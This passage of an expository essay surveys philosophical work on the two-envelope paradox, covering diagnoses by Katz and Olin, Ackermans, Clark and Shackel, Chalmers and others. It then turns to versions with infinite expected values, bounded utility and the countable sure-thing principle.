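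Cargile's case passes this test, as it passed the rule about averages, so the player can treat the sum in A as fixed without looking at it. Ackermans's condition therefore gives the right result for all three tables, which the objection that the states are incomplete doesn't do alone.

It also explains why the player gets contradictory advice if she fixes the sum in B instead. One table leaves out her uncertainty about the amount in A, and the other leaves out her uncertainty about the amount in B. Both uncertainties matter, so neither table is a good guide, and their disagreement isn't surprising.

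Ackermans describes this diagnosis as similar to Katz and Olin's. Both find that the fixed-sum table leaves out something the player has to take into account. But Katz and Olin hold that it omits possible states of the world, while Ackermans holds that it may list every state and still omit information about the stakes.

### The exchange with Sutton

Peter Sutton replied to Katz and Olin in *Mind* in 2010, and they answered that year in *Conditionals, Probabilities, and Utilities*. According to Tyler, Sutton thinks the puzzle needs a probabilistic solution. If so, he rejects Katz and Olin's claim that the error comes earlier.

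Tyler also credits Sutton with the argument that an envelope's contents are already fixed when the player picks it, so swapping makes no difference if she hasn't looked inside. This can't be the whole solution, because in Cargile's case someone may also have filled both envelopes before the player arrives, yet she should swap. Tyler's brief remarks include neither Sutton's objections to the two diagnoses nor Katz and Olin's answer, so we can't tell from them which objections the answer meets.

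There is still a good case for a probabilistic solution, whether or not it is Sutton's. The player can avoid the objection that her states are incomplete by supposing that A holds some particular sum n. On that supposition, B holds either 2n or n/2, and these cover every possibility. She can then argue that if she would swap whatever n is, she should swap now.

This reasoning is sound in Cargile's case but fails in the $1-to-$8 example, because A might hold $8. The two cases differ only in their probabilities. In both, the player lists her states in the same way, and the payoffs follow from her suppositions without any doubtful conditionals.

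Katz and Olin could reply that this is a new argument, since the original used n to name an actual sum and made no suppositions. That seems right, and it would protect their diagnosis of the fixed-sum formulation as they state it. They also have an advantage over Sutton on the versions by Smullyan and Langtry, which go wrong without using any probabilities he could correct. But the argument by supposition is a natural way to understand "let x be the amount in A", and an explanation for a player who reasons that way needs to address the probabilities.

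## When the amounts have no upper limit

The argument by supposition fails in the $1-to-$8 example because of a single amount, $8. If the amounts have no upper limit, we can choose the probabilities so that there is no such exception. Ackermans describes how to do this with a biased coin that lands tails two times out of three. Someone tosses the coin until it lands heads, then puts $2 in one envelope if that took one toss, $4 if it took two, $8 if it took three, and so on. The other envelope gets double that amount, and the player picks one of the two at random. Clark and Shackel credit the example to the philosopher John Broome, who published it in 1995 with all the amounts half as large.

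### Better at every amount

The smaller amount is $2^n with probability 1/3 · (2/3)^(n−1), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities sum to 1, and each pair of amounts is two-thirds as likely as the next smaller pair.

Suppose A holds $4. The pair is then either $2 and $4, which had a probability of 1/3, or $4 and $8, which had a probability of 2/9. Picking at random halves both figures, so their ratio is still 3 to 2. A is therefore the smaller with probability 2/5 and the larger with probability 3/5. The same is true of every amount above $2, so if A holds x, the expected value of B is

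2/5 · 2x + 3/5 · x/2 = 1.1x.

A player who knew what was in A would have a reason to swap, whatever the amount. For example, if A holds $2, B certainly holds $4. But the envelopes are symmetrical, so a player who knew what was in B would always have a reason to keep A.

B can be worth more than A on average at every amount A might hold only if the expected values are infinite. Gill gives a short proof. If A's expected value were finite, averaging over those amounts would make B's expected value higher than A's. But the player picked at random, so the two expected values are equal, which is a contradiction.

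In the example, the smaller amount's expected value is $2 · 1/3 + $4 · 2/9 + $8 · 4/27 + …, or about $0.67 + $0.89 + $1.19 + …. Each term is a third larger than the one before, so the sum grows without limit. The expectation is therefore called infinite, even though every possible payoff is finite.

Katz and Olin may not discuss this version. They don't mention unlimited amounts in their abstract, and their paper isn't among the nine works Ackermans cites on the infinite version. This evidence is only indirect. Either way, we can still ask whether their diagnoses would apply.

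Katz and Olin's objections don't seem to apply to this version of the argument. The player's states are now "A holds $2 and B holds $4", "A holds $4 and B holds $2", and so on through every pair. Each state gives both payoffs, so she doesn't need the conditionals that Katz and Olin reject in the first formulation. Her list also includes every possibility, so it avoids their objection to the fixed-sum formulation. They could fairly reply that this is a different argument from the two they set out to diagnose, but then their claim that the error comes before any question of probability or expected utility doesn't extend to it. The payoffs, states and probabilities are all correct, so the mistake must lie in how the player gets from "better at every amount" to "swap now".

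### Adding up the gains

To compare A and B, the player can multiply the expected value of B at each amount by the probability of that amount, add up the results, and do the same for A. Every term in the sum for B is larger than the matching term in the sum for A, so B would be worth more if the sums were finite. But both are infinite, so neither is greater than the other. Ackermans notes that the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy gave this diagnosis in 1997.

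The player could instead try to average what she would gain by swapping. If the pair is $2 and $4, she gains $2 with probability 1/6 and loses $2 with probability 1/6, which contributes +1/3 and −1/3 to the average. The next pair contributes +4/9 and −4/9, and the one after that +16/27 and −16/27. The total depends on how she groups these terms:

| Grouping | Sum | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By pair | (1/3 − 1/3) + (4/9 − 4/9) + … | Always 0 |
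| By the amount in A | 1/3 + (−1/3 + 4/9) + (−4/9 + 16/27) + … | 1/3, 4/9, 16/27, rising without limit |
| By the amount in B | −1/3 + (1/3 − 4/9) + (4/9 − 16/27) + … | −1/3, −4/9, −16/27, falling without limit |

Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, compares this with the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which seems to add up to 0 or 1 depending on where one puts the brackets. Neither series has a sum, so on Norton's view the expected gain from swapping does not exist. Playing many times doesn't produce one either, because Norton proves that the average gain never settles down, as rare, enormous pairs keep shifting it. After enough games, the average is more likely than not to be over a million dollars away from zero.

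Clark and Shackel think there is more to explain, because the paradox doesn't depend on a total that grows without limit. In their main example, the smaller amount is $1 with probability 1/6, $2 with probability 1/3, $4 with probability 11/48, and so on. Each later amount is more than half as likely as the one before, but the ratio approaches a half. Swapping again looks better at every amount. This time, grouping by the amount in A gives an average gain of 7/12 of a dollar, or about 58 cents. Grouping by the amount in B gives an equal loss, and grouping by pair gives zero.

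Katz and Olin argue that only the grouping by pair is correct, because it respects the symmetry of the puzzle at every stage of the addition. If the player groups by the amount in A and stops at $8, she has counted the gain from exchanging $8 for $16 but not the equally likely loss from exchanging $16 for $8. Wherever she stops, her sum includes a gain without its matching loss.

Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, object that this goes beyond standard decision theory. An infinite sum gives an expected utility only if it converges absolutely, meaning it would still be finite if every loss were counted as a gain. Otherwise, rearranging the terms can change the result. The sum of gains and losses from swapping doesn't converge absolutely, so standard theory doesn't rank the two options. They also think the appeal to symmetry begs the question. Someone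 who prefers to group by the amount in A can agree that every gain has a matching loss somewhere in the infinite sum, but deny that the two must appear together at each stage. And if symmetry is a good reason to treat the envelopes alike, the calculation isn't needed.

Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, reply that ordinary convergence is enough and that averaging conditional expectations is a standard technique. The first point makes no difference here, because the individual gains and losses in both examples don't converge in the ordinary sense either. Their better argument concerns a variant in which someone fills A first and then uses a chance process to put either double or half that amount in B. For each amount in A, the probabilities of double and half are the same as before. They think the player should clearly swap in this variant, but the expected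 gain is undefined, as it is in the original puzzle, so standard theory gives no recommendation in either case. They propose grouping the gains and losses according to the causal structure, or how the money got into the envelopes. That favours grouping by pair in the original puzzle and by the amount in A in the variant.

The two sides also disagree about a player who opens A before deciding whether to swap. Clark and Shackel argue that she should be indifferent unless she finds the smallest possible amount, since always swapping brings no gain on average. Meacham and Weisberg answer that an average over all the amounts is irrelevant once she knows which amount she has. They are surely right. If she finds $16 in the biased-coin example, B holds $32 with probability 2/5 and $8 with probability 3/5, so she can expect to gain $1.60 by swapping. Norton adds that in repeated play she would gain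 that much on average over the games in which A holds $16.

### From every case to the whole

Swapping is not always better when it has the higher expected value in every cell of a partition, even though this test requires no adding up across cells. *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (Chalmers 2002) shows this with a partition in which each cell is one possible amount in A. Someone fills each envelope separately by tossing a fair coin until it lands heads, and puts in $2^n if that takes n tosses. As in the St. Petersburg paradox, the expected value of each envelope is infinite. Any amount A turns out to hold is finite, so B has the higher expected value whatever that amount is. But the envelopes were filled in the same way, and the fact that any actual amount in A would fall short of its infinite expected value is no reason to swap before seeing it.

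This principle compares average payoffs within each group of states, and B has the higher average in every group. Ordinary dominance, which is easy to confuse with it, requires an option to pay more in every possible state. Swapping doesn't meet that requirement, since B holds less than A in half the cases.

Norton gives another counterexample, with no envelopes and no doubling. A casino and a player each draw marbles from an urn that starts with one white marble and one black. Each time they draw a black marble, they put it back and add another black one. Each side's score is the number of draws it takes to get the white marble. The lower scorer pays the higher scorer twice the square of the lower score, in dollars. Whatever the casino's score, the player's expected gain is at least $1. But the rules are the same for both sides, so the game can't favour the player.

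Chalmers concludes that the two-envelope paradox needs two diagnoses. If the expected values are finite, B isn't better at some amounts, and the player has ignored the probabilities. If they are infinite, B may be better at every amount, but it doesn't follow that she should swap. Chalmers suggests that the principle may be safe when the expected values are finite and the sums converge absolutely, and leaves open how far one could relax these conditions.

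Another argument for swapping relies on the player's future preferences. Suppose she will open A after choosing. She already knows that she will then put a positive value on having swapped. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discuss a principle they call preference reflection, on which the value someone gives an option now should match the value she expects to give it later. It seems to follow that she should swap. Ackermans replies that the present value of swapping is undefined, so it can't match the positive value she expects to give it later. Either preference reflection is false or nobody should have probabilities like these.

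If she is going to open B instead, she can expect to wish she had kept A. So the principle would also make her choice between two sealed envelopes depend on which one she will open afterwards, which is strange.

Ackermans applies a related principle from the philosopher Alan Hájek, under which people should avoid an option if they are certain they will later rationally wish they had taken the other. Hájek makes an exception when this is true of both options. If the player opens whichever envelope she ends up with, the exception applies, because she will prefer the other one either way. The principle supports swapping only if she will open A whether or not she swaps.

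### When a coin fills the second envelope

In their argument from causal structure, Clark and Shackel assume that the player should swap when someone fills A first and chance then determines B. Lee (2013), in *The Two-envelope Paradox: Asymmetrical Cases*, considers a case like Cargile's, in which a fair coin sets B at double or half the amount in A. Against this assumption, Lee argues that B is not preferable if the expected values are infinite, and that all the arguments other philosophers have given for preferring B fail.

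A simple example supports Lee. Envelope A holds $2, $4, $8 and so on, with each amount three-quarters as likely as the one before, and a fair coin decides whether B holds double or half of A's amount. Whatever A holds, B is worth 1.25 times as much on average. If B holds $8, A holds either $4 or $16. Since $16 is 9/16 as likely as $4, A is worth $8.32 on average. The same calculation makes A worth 1.04 times as much as B whenever B holds $4 or more, and if B holds $1 or $2, A holds twice as much. So whichever envelope is opened, and whatever amount is in it, the other is worth more on average, even though a coin toss determined B's amount from A's.

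Clark and Shackel can still say that the player should group by A because the amount in A came first. But they would have to explain why the order of events matters to someone who only wants the most money. Cargile's coin case is a good test of a diagnosis when the expected values are finite, but it isn't clear what the right answer is when they are infinite.

### The price of unbounded utility

So far, every dollar has been worth the same to the player, so her utility has no upper bound. Diminishing returns alone wouldn't remove the difficulty, because if her utility still rises without limit, someone could fill the envelopes with larger sums so that the *utilities* double from one amount to the next.

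Such a player would prefer B if she knew the amount in A, whatever it was, and would prefer A if she knew the amount in B. If an option that is better in every case is also better overall, she must prefer each envelope to the other, which is impossible. She must therefore either reject that principle for infinite sets of cases, as Chalmers does, or reject unbounded utility.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, make a strong case for keeping the principle. The statistician Leonard Savage built decision theory on a finite version, the sure-thing principle. Russell and Isaacs extend it to any countable partition, one whose cells can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and argue that the usual reasons for the finite version support the countable one equally well.

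Katz and Olin's main example is about Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg gamble. A stranger offers her a ticket for a separate St. Petersburg gamble, plus $100, in exchange for hers. She spends $50 travelling to make the trade. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won, so she could have known from the start that she would be better off at home. In a variant, Lin pays $50 to avoid finding out what her own ticket has won, because she foresees that knowing would lead her to make a bad trade.

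Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend people in this position by arguing that each choice is rational when the person makes it, and that the only problem is that her earlier self can't control her later one. Russell and Isaacs answer that the same defence would excuse someone who violates Savage's finite principle. That seems correct, so anyone who drops only the countable version needs a reason that applies specifically to infinite cases. The envelope case may provide one, since the finite principle alone can't produce the contradictory conclusions about which envelope to choose.

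Together with some standard assumptions, the countable principle rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from some fixed baseline. For a player who values every dollar equally, $2, $4, $8 and so on is such a sequence. This restriction is weaker than a bound on utility because it allows some things to be infinitely better than others. For example, someone might prefer any chance of visiting the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park. Those preferences satisfy the principle, although no real numbers could represent them. Russell and Isaacs show that the permitted preferences are exactly those that finite or infinite lists of bounded utilities can represent, where a later entry matters only if all the earlier ones are tied.

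A bound on utility removes the envelope paradox. Suppose the player gains nothing from money beyond $1,024. If she finds $1,024 in the biased-coin example, swapping can't make her better off and has a 3/5 chance of costing her $512, so she should keep A. More generally, bounded utilities have finite expected values, so Gill's proof applies to them, and swapping can't be better for every amount she might find.

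But bounding utility also causes problems. Russell and Isaacs quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who points out that a person with bounded utility would have to give up a thousand years of perfect happiness for a Snickers bar today, if those years started far enough in the future. They also discuss a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Methuselah would pay a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, provided the extra life was long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but they violate both the countable principle and any bound on utility. Russell and Isaacs admit that they don't know what to think.

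Gill calls bounded utility a "cheap way out" for a different reason. Suppose someone cuts off the list of amounts so far up that a million games would hardly ever reach the limit. The expected value is now finite, but it is far above any average the player is likely to see, and swapping still looks better at almost every amount she could realistically find. Gill concludes that expected value is a poor guide even here. But it gives the right answer about swapping unopened envelopes, because the rare large losses exactly cancel the gains. Gill's complaint applies better to using expected values to predict what a player will actually win.

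Later work finds the same conflict in ethics. Russell, in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, examines fanaticism, the view that for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better. Methuselah's preferences about a dollar and a longer life follow this pattern. One argument for fanaticism relies on a reflection principle, but the general form of that principle is inconsistent with fanaticism. A restricted version can still support the view, and every remaining consistent position is very strange.
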